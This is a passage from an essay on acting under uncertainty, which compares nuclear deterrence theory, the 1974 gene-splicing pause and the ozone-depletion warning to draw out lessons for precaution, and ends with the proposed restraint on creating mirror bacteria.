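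In Dupuy's account, cutting ε from one in a hundred to one in a billion makes deterrence more reliable, but cutting it to zero makes deterrence collapse. Schelling's argument has no such jump at zero. In the example above, the threat stops working when the chance of war falls below about 1%, because the expected loss no longer exceeds the prize. Dupuy takes this odd jump as a sign that something like an indeterminacy principle is at work, but that label doesn't explain it. Ordinary decision theory produces the same jump if the loss is infinite, because any chance above zero then outweighs any prize. That requires no new theory of time, although it brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

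Dupuy also uses one symbol for two quantities that are separate in Schelling's argument: the chance of war if somebody attacks, and the overall chance of war. A 2% chance that an attack would lead to war can deter every attack, leaving the overall chance of war close to zero. Dupuy anticipates this objection and replies that the mere possibility of an accident is not what makes deterrence work, because projected time has no branches, but this reply will persuade only someone who already accepts projected time.

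According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), which compares Dupuy's ideas with those of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful, much as Henri Poincaré thought a physicist might choose a geometry for its convenience. He doesn't ask anyone to accept his theory as true. So it matters whether branching time would motivate people just as well. The paper argues that, for climate change, it might motivate them better. People facing powerful opponents may fight harder if they think the outcome is undecided, whereas being told that disaster is fated could discourage them. Dupuy also needs people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future, although some of them profit from the present course.

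Dupuy replies to the charge of fatalism that a fated catastrophe has no fixed date, so people may be able to postpone it for ever. His advice is then hard to distinguish from that of someone who believes in branching time and takes a small yearly risk seriously, since both would tell governments never to relax.

It is also hard to say what evidence could count against Dupuy. He gives deterrence a probability of 1−ε of working and attributes any failure to accident, so both peace and war fit his account. He acknowledges that no historical data can settle whether deterrence works, and therefore argues from first principles. But if usefulness is the test, researchers could measure whether people who are told that a disaster is fated do more to prevent it than people who are told it has a 2% chance. Dupuy relies instead on parables and on allies such as William Perry, a former American defence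 secretary, who described nuclear war in public in the hope of averting it. Perry's descriptions work equally well as warnings about one of several possible futures.

### Two near misses

Schelling's account is easier to compare with the historical record because it implies that leaders will draw back when they feel they are losing control of events. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 offers some support. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with a knot in it, and might tighten the knot until neither could untie it. Two days later he agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance about American missiles in Turkey. The two leaders could have feared losing control even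 if, as one letter to the journal Inference objects, there was no real talk of deterrence during the crisis.

The Cuban missile crisis also provides evidence that uncertainty can increase the risk of war. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. After talking to two fellow officers, the captain calmed down and surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that he came so close to firing. If Orlov was right, the torpedo increased the risk of war without deterring the American crews, because they didn't know it was there.

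On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellites were new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov's doubts about the equipment helped prevent a mistake, and the same false warning from a more trusted system could have been more dangerous. How close this came to war is uncertain, because officers above him would have had to accept the warning and political leaders would have had to order a launch.

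### Luck or deterrence?

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, credited luck with protecting humanity during the Cold War. *Mad Made World*, an essay in *Inference* adapted from Dupuy's French, quotes him telling a film-maker, "We lucked out." McNamara thought the world had come within inches of destruction twenty or thirty times.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, disagrees. In a letter to Inference, he argues that technical, procedural and human barriers against accidental use worked as intended, and that it is debatable whether false alarms ever brought the world close to catastrophe. He suggests that the tens of thousands of people who have handled nuclear weapons must have taken exceptional care. He regards the Cuban crisis as perhaps the only close call, and asks why one nuclear torpedo would inevitably have led to the end of life on Earth. It would not necessarily have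 done so, but an attack that killed hundreds of American sailors in the middle of that crisis would have created the kind of danger that Schelling described, and with it a serious risk of catastrophe.

Dupuy replied by citing Perry's view that the danger of a nuclear catastrophe is greater now than in the Cold War, and called Tertrais's optimism naive or partisan. Perry's view shows that an experienced official is worried, but it doesn't address the point about safeguards. Elsewhere Dupuy notes, more carefully, that luck is a weak explanation because chance may have caused a dangerous incident as well as ended it.

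Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, offered a better way to sort the cases in an interview with CIVICA, an alliance of European universities. He separated cases in which control was enough to prevent an unwanted explosion from cases that required something else, which he counts as luck. Petrov's decision is hard to place because Tertrais could call it a human safeguard that worked, while someone following Pelopidas could ask whether another officer on duty that night would have judged the same way. American control over the crisis had failed before the captain of B-59 calmed down.

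Deterrence and luck may both have helped prevent nuclear war. Fear of retaliation can explain why no leader has chosen to start one, but it cannot explain why none has started through a false alarm or the actions of a captain cut off from command. Good safeguards, good luck or both must have prevented that.

### How small risks add up

Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war becomes large over a long enough period. If the chance of war is p in every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1−(1−p)^n. At 1% a year, the chance of a war within 80 years is 1−0.99^80, or about 55%.

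| Chance of war each year | Chance of at least one war in 80 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 98% | 2% |

As the last column shows, eighty years without war would have been very surprising if the yearly risk had been 5%, so the long peace is strong evidence against a risk that high. Snow's certainty is even less plausible, since a 99% chance of war within a decade would require a risk of about 37% a year. But the record barely helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Schelling made a similar point when he wrote that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to decide that it is safe.

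The formula also limits how McNamara's "within inches" can be read. If twenty near misses had each carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about one in a million. At 2% each, it would have been 67%. His phrase is therefore believable if it means that a few things had to go right, but not if it means that war was as likely as not each time.

The risk of nuclear war probably rises sharply in a crisis, so treating it as constant is only a convenience. Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If the chance of war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 79 years, the chance of at least one war over the whole period was about 38%, most of it from the Cuban crisis. None of these figures is a risk in Knight's narrow sense of a measurable probability.

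Eighty years of avoiding nuclear war by luck do not make the next year more dangerous. Dupuy commits the gambler's fallacy when he writes that luck must one day grow tired of the coin coming up heads, all the more because this should have happened long ago. The total chance of disaster does grow with the length of time people have to survive, but disaster need not be certain even in the long run. If the yearly risk were 1% for ten years and then halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Reducing the yearly risk can therefore prevent a war rather than just delay it.

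### Which doubts to keep and which to remove

Uncertainty about what would happen after an attack helps to deter one in Schelling's theory, but uncertainty about whether an attack has begun can make one more likely. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could reason themselves into war. Each may be tempted to strike first because the other might, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way, so a small initial fear grows as each side considers the other's.

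Dupuy notes that nobody can tell whether an approaching ballistic missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead until it lands, and that Russia has decided to treat any missile approaching its territory as a nuclear attack. In this case, uncertainty leaves less time to think and makes retaliation more likely.

A government can protect itself against false warnings by making sure it can wait before retaliating. Tertrais points out that American policy under Ronald Reagan was not to rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning alone, although bombers, which can turn back, might take off. An adviser to Bill Clinton later described a policy of confirming nuclear explosions before retaliating. A government can wait only if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Some ignorance about arsenals is therefore useful, because a country that cannot find all of its enemy's submarines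 cannot plan on disarming it.

Uncertainty about the size of an enemy's arsenal is less helpful, because military planners who don't know what the enemy has tend to prepare for the worst. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. Later treaties let inspectors check what each side had built or destroyed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried, and allowed on-site inspections to confirm their removal. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, which satellite images cannot show. The treaty did not require either country to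 reveal where its submarines were at sea.

Much of this system is gone. The United States left the 1987 treaty on 2 August 2019, after it and Russia had accused each other of cheating. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections.

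In late 2026 the two countries therefore have to judge each other's long-range forces mainly from satellites and other intelligence. The direct line remains, as does a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile tests, which Russia said in 2023 it would continue to observe. Both can help prevent a test launch from being mistaken for an attack, but neither shows how many warheads are on a missile in its silo. Planners on each side have less reason than before to assume a low number.

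## Gene splicing and ozone: two warnings given in 1974

In the summer of 1974, two groups of scientists warned of dangers that might not have existed, and neither could point to any damage. On 28 June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Four weeks later, in *Science*, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Biologists soon became less worried about these experiments, and most of the restrictions on them were lifted. Ozone loss turned out to be a worse problem than the chemists had estimated, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover before the 2060s.

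### A pause in the laboratory

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species into what they called recombinant DNA, and put it into a bacterium, which copied the new genes every time it divided. They mostly used *E. coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as perhaps the best-understood species in the world. It was easy to grow, and the laboratory strain was not virulent. But other strains live in the human gut, and biologists feared that a laboratory worker might carry home a bacterium with a harmful new gene.

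Berg, who worked at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting the materials for the same kind of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked".

In April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The signatories said the dangers were possible rather than demonstrated. They wanted others to wait until someone had tried to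 evaluate the hazards, and accepted that this would postpone worthwhile research.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 gene-splicing pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. The nearest precedent *Time* found was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data but not to stop their experiments. The 1974 pause was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories had the skills and materials, the request covered only some experiments, and people expected it to end within months.

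### Containment matched to the estimated hazard

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Lawyers and journalists attended too. Nobody had the data to calculate the odds of an outbreak, so the scientists ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and asked for stronger barriers for those ranked higher.

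Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, described four levels of containment. Careful technique at an ordinary bench was enough for the safest work. The most hazardous work they allowed needed an isolated laboratory kept at low air pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. They wanted a few experiments deferred, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also relied on using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The biologist Sydney Brenner had championed this idea at the meeting.

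The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. For some experiments it required a strain so weak that no more than one cell in a hundred million could preserve the foreign genes outside special laboratory conditions. This standard replaced something nobody could measure, the chance that a spliced microbe would start an epidemic, with something a laboratory could test by counting surviving cells. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took more than a year to build a strain that met the standard, much longer than people at Asilomar had expected.

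Reassuring evidence soon followed. Infectious disease experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* lacked many of the traits it would need to cause an epidemic, and that a few added genes would not supply them. That year biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium given such a gene would usually fail to make a working protein from it. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly. They gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and the mice did not catch the virus.

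The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and exempted most experiments with the laboratory strain over the next few years. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, notes that people still disagree about the episode's wider meaning. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think that the pause had been a mistake. He may be right that it prevented no harm, since the bacteria would probably have been harmless anyway. But nobody had shown that in 1974, and the restrictions while scientists found out were modest. They went without certain experiments for about seven months, then followed awkward rules for many others for a few years. The scientists at Asilomar also left aside deliberate misuse, and rules that prevent accidents in honest laboratories do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon.

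### A safe chemical with an unexpected effect

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had seemed an obvious improvement in safety. When manufacturers introduced them around 1930, refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found them in the air everywhere he sampled it, and in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

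Rowland wondered where the gases eventually went. They don't dissolve in rain and hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift about for decades until some reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer in people and more harm to plants and animals.

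Rowland sent an early copy of the paper to Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist in Stockholm who had already shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that Crutzen invited him over to lecture that April. Crutzen also modelled what would happen if people went on using CFCs. According to ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen The engineer and the ozone hole*, he found losses of up to 40%. That figure was for ozone about 40 kilometres up, where there is little of it, so the loss in the whole column of air would have been far smaller.

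### Waiting for proof

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Meanwhile, it argued that nobody had measured any loss and that the forecasts were computer projections built on uncertain assumptions. Both claims were true, but ozone varies naturally by season and year, so nobody could have detected a loss of one or two percent, and the company was in effect waiting for measurable damage before it would help prevent it.

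The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans after 1978 as a precaution, since substitutes were available. A 1995 article in *Physics Today* reports that other uses grew enough to offset such cuts, and that world production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990.

CFCs last so long that they build up in the air even when production is steady. If a gas survives for 50 years on average, as one of the most common CFCs does, and factories release a million tons of it every year, the amount in the air keeps rising towards 50 million tons. If the factories then close, about half of the gas is still there 35 years later.

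By 1984, further research had made the danger look less urgent. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. It raised the estimate to more than 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government that had waited for better models would have concluded by then that the problem was shrinking.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen to nearly half its early-1970s level in October 1984. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software flagged such low values as suspect and the NASA team was still checking them. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives measurements for the lowest point of each year's hole, which show how quickly it developed. Ozone is measured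 in Dobson units, and before 1979 nobody had observed a value below 220.

| Year | Lowest ozone reading (Dobson units) |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 194 |
| 1982 | 173 |
| 1983 | 154 |
| 1985 | 124 |
| 1994 | 73 |

Crutzen (1997), in *The stratospheric ozone hole*, called the discovery one of the greatest surprises in the history of atmospheric science. The models had left out a process, much as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had left out lithium-7. Thin clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on the surface of their particles convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. Nearly all the ozone between about 15 and 21 kilometres now disappears each spring, far below the altitude where Crutzen's first model had put the worst losses.

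### The treaty and the slow recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole. The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. That would not have been enough, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. But the negotiators had also agreed to review the science regularly and tighten the limits if necessary. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996 for richer countries.

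DuPont reversed its position between those steps. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too, and nine days later the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The speed of this reversal suggests that honest doubt had played some part in the delay, alongside self-interest and the kind of disbelief that Dupuy describes. The evidence is imperfect because the company's interests had also changed. The treaty was about to halve its market and create a new one for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply.

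According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. It also cites the 2022 international assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

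The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) says researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that industrial leaks and space debris could delay global recovery by up to ten years. The industrial leaks are of substances that the treaty exempts when factories use them as raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption was based on an assumption that only 0.5% would escape.

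The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful ring of winds around the South Pole. One of the scientists estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. Violations of the treaty can also go undetected for a while. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, researchers could trace much of the increase to eastern China because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind. Many regions have no such stations, and at their meeting in November 2026 the treaty's members could not agree on arrangements for new ones.

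### Why one mistake was cheaper to correct

Biologists could test whether a spliced microbe was dangerous in a sealed room, so that only the room was at risk if it was. CFCs could not be contained this way. Their main uses released them sooner or later, and within a couple of years gas sprayed in Ohio had mixed through the whole lower atmosphere, so any harm it caused could affect everyone.

CFCs also accumulated in the atmosphere. Pausing gene-splicing experiments for seven months removed nearly all exposure during that time, but decades of earlier CFC emissions would keep destroying ozone even after production stopped, so each year of argument added to the harm later people would face. Gene splicing could have become the more lasting danger if a dangerous organism had escaped and multiplied, which is why the biologists were right to worry before they had evidence.

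The timing of the evidence mattered most. Biologists answered much of their question within five years by testing weakened bacteria and infected mice, without having to release anything. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974 on the basis of laboratory work, but clear evidence from the atmosphere came only eleven years later, when scientists found that the ozone layer was already damaged.

The correction came in time partly because scientists had already studied, in the early 1970s, whether large fleets of supersonic airliners would harm the ozone layer. Few of the aircraft ever flew, but the dispute over them had produced chemists who knew how ozone breaks down. In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine does. He wrote that if industry had developed bromine compounds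 in place of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to identify the cause.

He may have exaggerated the luck slightly. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so industry had reasons to prefer chlorine. But those reasons had nothing to do with ozone, and when manufacturers wanted bromine for fire extinguishers, they used it without knowing the danger.

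Chlorine would also have damaged the ozone layer far beyond Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated planet had lost about two thirds of its ozone. They had to guess the growth rate, and a real society would presumably have reacted long before 2065. But because the gases last for decades, its reaction would have been slow to help.

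### Why doubt can raise the expected harm

DuPont treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. If damage grows faster than exposure, the arithmetic points the other way. Suppose that damage is the square of exposure. An exposure known to be 3 then costs 9. Now suppose experts can say only that exposure will be 1.5 or 4.5, with an even chance of each. The average is still 3, but the expected cost is

(1.5² + 4.5²) / 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 11.25

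Compared with the certain case, the good outcome saves 6.75 and the bad one costs an extra 11.25. They are equally likely, so doubt makes the gamble worse. In general, if exposure X has an average of μ and a variance of σ², then

E[X²] = μ² + σ²

and the variance is exactly the extra cost of not knowing. If the two possibilities were 0 and 6, the expected cost would be 18, twice the cost of a sure 3. Mathematicians call the wider result Jensen's inequality. It holds for any damage curve that gets steeper as exposure rises.

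Ozone loss follows such a curve over part of its range. Most of the loss over Antarctica comes from a cycle in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, so doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide destroys ozone about four times as fast. The 1995 Nobel Prize press release compared the ozone layer to an Achilles heel that apparently moderate changes could seriously injure. The curve eventually levels off, because once the ozone at some height is gone, more chlorine does no further harm there. Where damage levels off, uncertainty lowers the expected harm.

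A higher expected cost also does not automatically justify stronger action. A measure that removes one unit of exposure, whatever the total, reduces the expected cost from 9 to 4 if exposure is known and from 11.25 to 6.25 if it is uncertain, so it saves 5 either way. A measure that halves exposure saves 6.75 if exposure is known and about 8.4 if it is uncertain. Cuts in CFCs were closer to halving, because the main doubt was how much ozone each ton would destroy. Halving emissions would roughly halve the effect, however large it proved to be, so greater doubt made the cuts more valuable.

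Containment is better still, because it removes the bad outcome and leaves the good one unchanged. If a barrier keeps exposure from ever going above 3, exposure is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, and the expected harm falls to about 5.6. Biologists could contain their experiments without knowing which outcome was the true one.

This arithmetic assumes that uncertainty widens the range of possibilities without changing their average. In practice, new research usually changes the average too. The academy's falling estimates moved it in what turned out to be the wrong direction. The arithmetic shows that uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing about a danger that grows at an increasing rate, but it can't be used to find the average.

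### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people who want to steer a technology face a dilemma. Early on they can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the problems of traffic and pollution, they had built their cities around cars.

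Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose faults would show up quickly and be cheap to fix, and to keep alternatives in use so that nobody came to depend on one design.

Gene splicing fits the early half of his dilemma. In 1974 nobody knew its effects, and a letter from eleven people was enough to stop some of the work. But the biologists then worked behind barriers until they understood the hazard. A technology that people can study in confinement partly escapes the dilemma, because they can learn a good deal about it while it is still easy to change.

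CFCs fit the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, although some uses were much harder to give up than others. American companies replaced them in spray cans within a few years. Refrigerators and air conditioners had compressors and seals designed around them, and hospitals and food suppliers depended on the machines. But once the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, chemists found them faster than industry had predicted. This is a reason to discount Collingridge's warning about the cost of late change a little when the cost estimates come from the people who would have to pay.

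He was also concerned mainly with social obstacles, such as investment and habit. For ozone, these were quicker to overcome than the physical ones. Most factories in rich countries switched within ten years of the treaty, but the chlorine they had already released will stay in the atmosphere for decades.

### Wildavsky and trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew almost the opposite lesson from ignorance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without first proving it harmless. Since nobody can prove this, the demand rules out the trials from which people learn. Wildavsky thought societies had become safer by making many small mistakes, correcting them, and growing richer and more capable. He called the result resilience, meaning the ability to cope with dangers that nobody foresaw. He argued that anticipation, his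 name for trying to prevent harm in advance, uses up money and effort on dangers that people merely imagine and loses the safety that a new technology would have brought.

Both warnings of 1974 offer him some support. Biologists guarded against tumour-causing bacteria that never appeared. CFCs replaced sulphur dioxide, a refrigerant that killed people in their homes. If manufacturers had kept using sulphur dioxide until someone proved CFCs harmless in every respect, more people would have been poisoned, and a safety review in 1930 would still not have asked about the stratosphere.

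But trial and error requires people to notice the error while it is small. CFCs were used worldwide for more than forty years without any visible harm. The warning came from theory, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky allowed that anticipation makes sense where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. That exception is too narrow to cover ozone, because people could not yet predict the loss well when the United States acted against spray cans in 1978. Estimates of the loss soon more than doubled, then fell by three quarters or more.

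The two approaches are also less opposed than he suggested. The NIH began with strict rules, allowed experiments behind barriers and relaxed the rules as results came in. This was trial and error, but the NIH limited the size of each trial according to how bad an error might be.

### How many alarms were false?

Wildavsky's case would be stronger if most warnings turned out to be mistaken, and in *But Is It True?* (1995) he argued that many environmental scares had rested on weak evidence. The European Environment Agency examined this charge in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The charge mattered to the agency because critics of the precautionary principle often say that the principle leads to needless regulation. The principle holds that lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection against grave harm.

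For that volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and compared the 88 they found with the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted as a precaution and later evidence showed the action was unnecessary. Four cases met this definition: the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a corn blight in the United States. They judged that most of the others involved a real danger, unsettled evidence, no government regulation, or regulation that had replaced one risk with another.

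Four out of 88 is under 5%, very low for a list that came largely from people looking for false alarms. This seriously weakens the claim that the well-known examples show precaution to be mostly a waste. It doesn't show that only 5% of precautionary rules are unnecessary, because the 88 weren't a random sample of all such rules. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues had already made this general point about hand-picked cases in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). To compare American and European regulation, they listed nearly 3,000 risks and sampled 100.

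The sorting is also open to dispute. It is reasonable not to count unsettled cases as false alarms, but some may turn out to be. Cases in which one risk replaced another are harder to classify. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create dangers of their own, and that a rule that considers the risks on only one side gives no guidance. Someone who agrees with him would also count a regulation that removed a real hazard but caused a larger one as a failure of precaution, even though the alarm was true. No list of cases will include the treatments that were never developed because of a rule.

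The count also gives equal weight to all mistakes, although some precautions are much easier to reverse than others. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine, which could not be removed once injected, appears to have given about one in 100,000 of them a nerve disorder that can paralyse. The restrictions on gene splicing may have been just as unnecessary, but the NIH could lift them once the evidence improved, and the postponed experiments could then go ahead.

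## Mirror bacteria: precaution before the danger can be tested

The worst fear about mirror bacteria is that they would spread around the world. Testing this would require making them first, and that step may be irreversible. Biologists who worried about gene splicing could study weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, and chemists who worried about ozone eventually got measurements from Antarctica, but neither approach would work here. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions like whether to make mirror bacteria, so this case is a good test of what the principle requires.

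### Life in reverse

Many molecules come in two versions that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Its internal chemistry would work as well as an ordinary bacterium's, because the reversed parts would fit each other. Evolution cannot turn existing life into mirror life, since it would have to reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium would exist only if someone built it.

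The danger comes from how mirror molecules would interact with ordinary ones. Immune cells recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and a receptor that binds a bacterial protein may not bind its mirror image, much as a right-hand glove doesn't fit a left hand. In people and other vertebrates, the immune system also cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the fragments to specialised cells, which help start antibody production. The enzymes that cut up the proteins evolved to fit ordinary ones.

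Outdoors, a mirror bacterium would resist the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, because these viruses have to enter a cell and use its machinery to reproduce. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

A mirror bacterium would mainly struggle to find food, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on these alone. Scientists could also engineer a mirror bacterium to use ordinary glucose. *Mirror life* (2025), the British Government Office for Science's notes from an expert roundtable, records participants' suggestion that the greatest threat might come from a photosynthetic version, which would make its own food.

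### How strong is the warning?

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out these concerns in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. It concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of its 38 authors had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that there was a major risk.

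The steps in their argument are not equally well supported. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Doctors and biologists also know that bacteria regularly pass through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and that a healthy immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues infer from separate molecules that a living mirror bacterium would escape this clearance, and they further infer that it would then multiply enough to kill. They say only that they cannot rule out the worst scenario, in which it invades many ecosystems and infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. That scenario depends on both inferences and on a comparison with invasive species.

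Experts at the British roundtable identified an uncertain step in this chain. The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less harmful, for example by preventing it from invading cells. According to the Government Office for Science, nobody knows how these effects would balance. The participants added that a mirror bacterium might cause harm without toxins, as a cancer does, by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space. It would still have to grow well on the limited range of nutrients it could use.

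Estimates of how soon mirror bacteria could be created also vary. Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could happen within 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. The British participants tended to think it was at least decades away, though they could not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

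### What researchers can test

Researchers can check parts of the argument without making a living mirror organism. Replacing every molecule in an experiment with its mirror image should leave the outcome unchanged, so a mirror version of a human immune protein should respond to an ordinary bacterium just as the ordinary protein would respond to a mirror bacterium. A laboratory could make the mirror protein and observe how it responds to ordinary bacteria.

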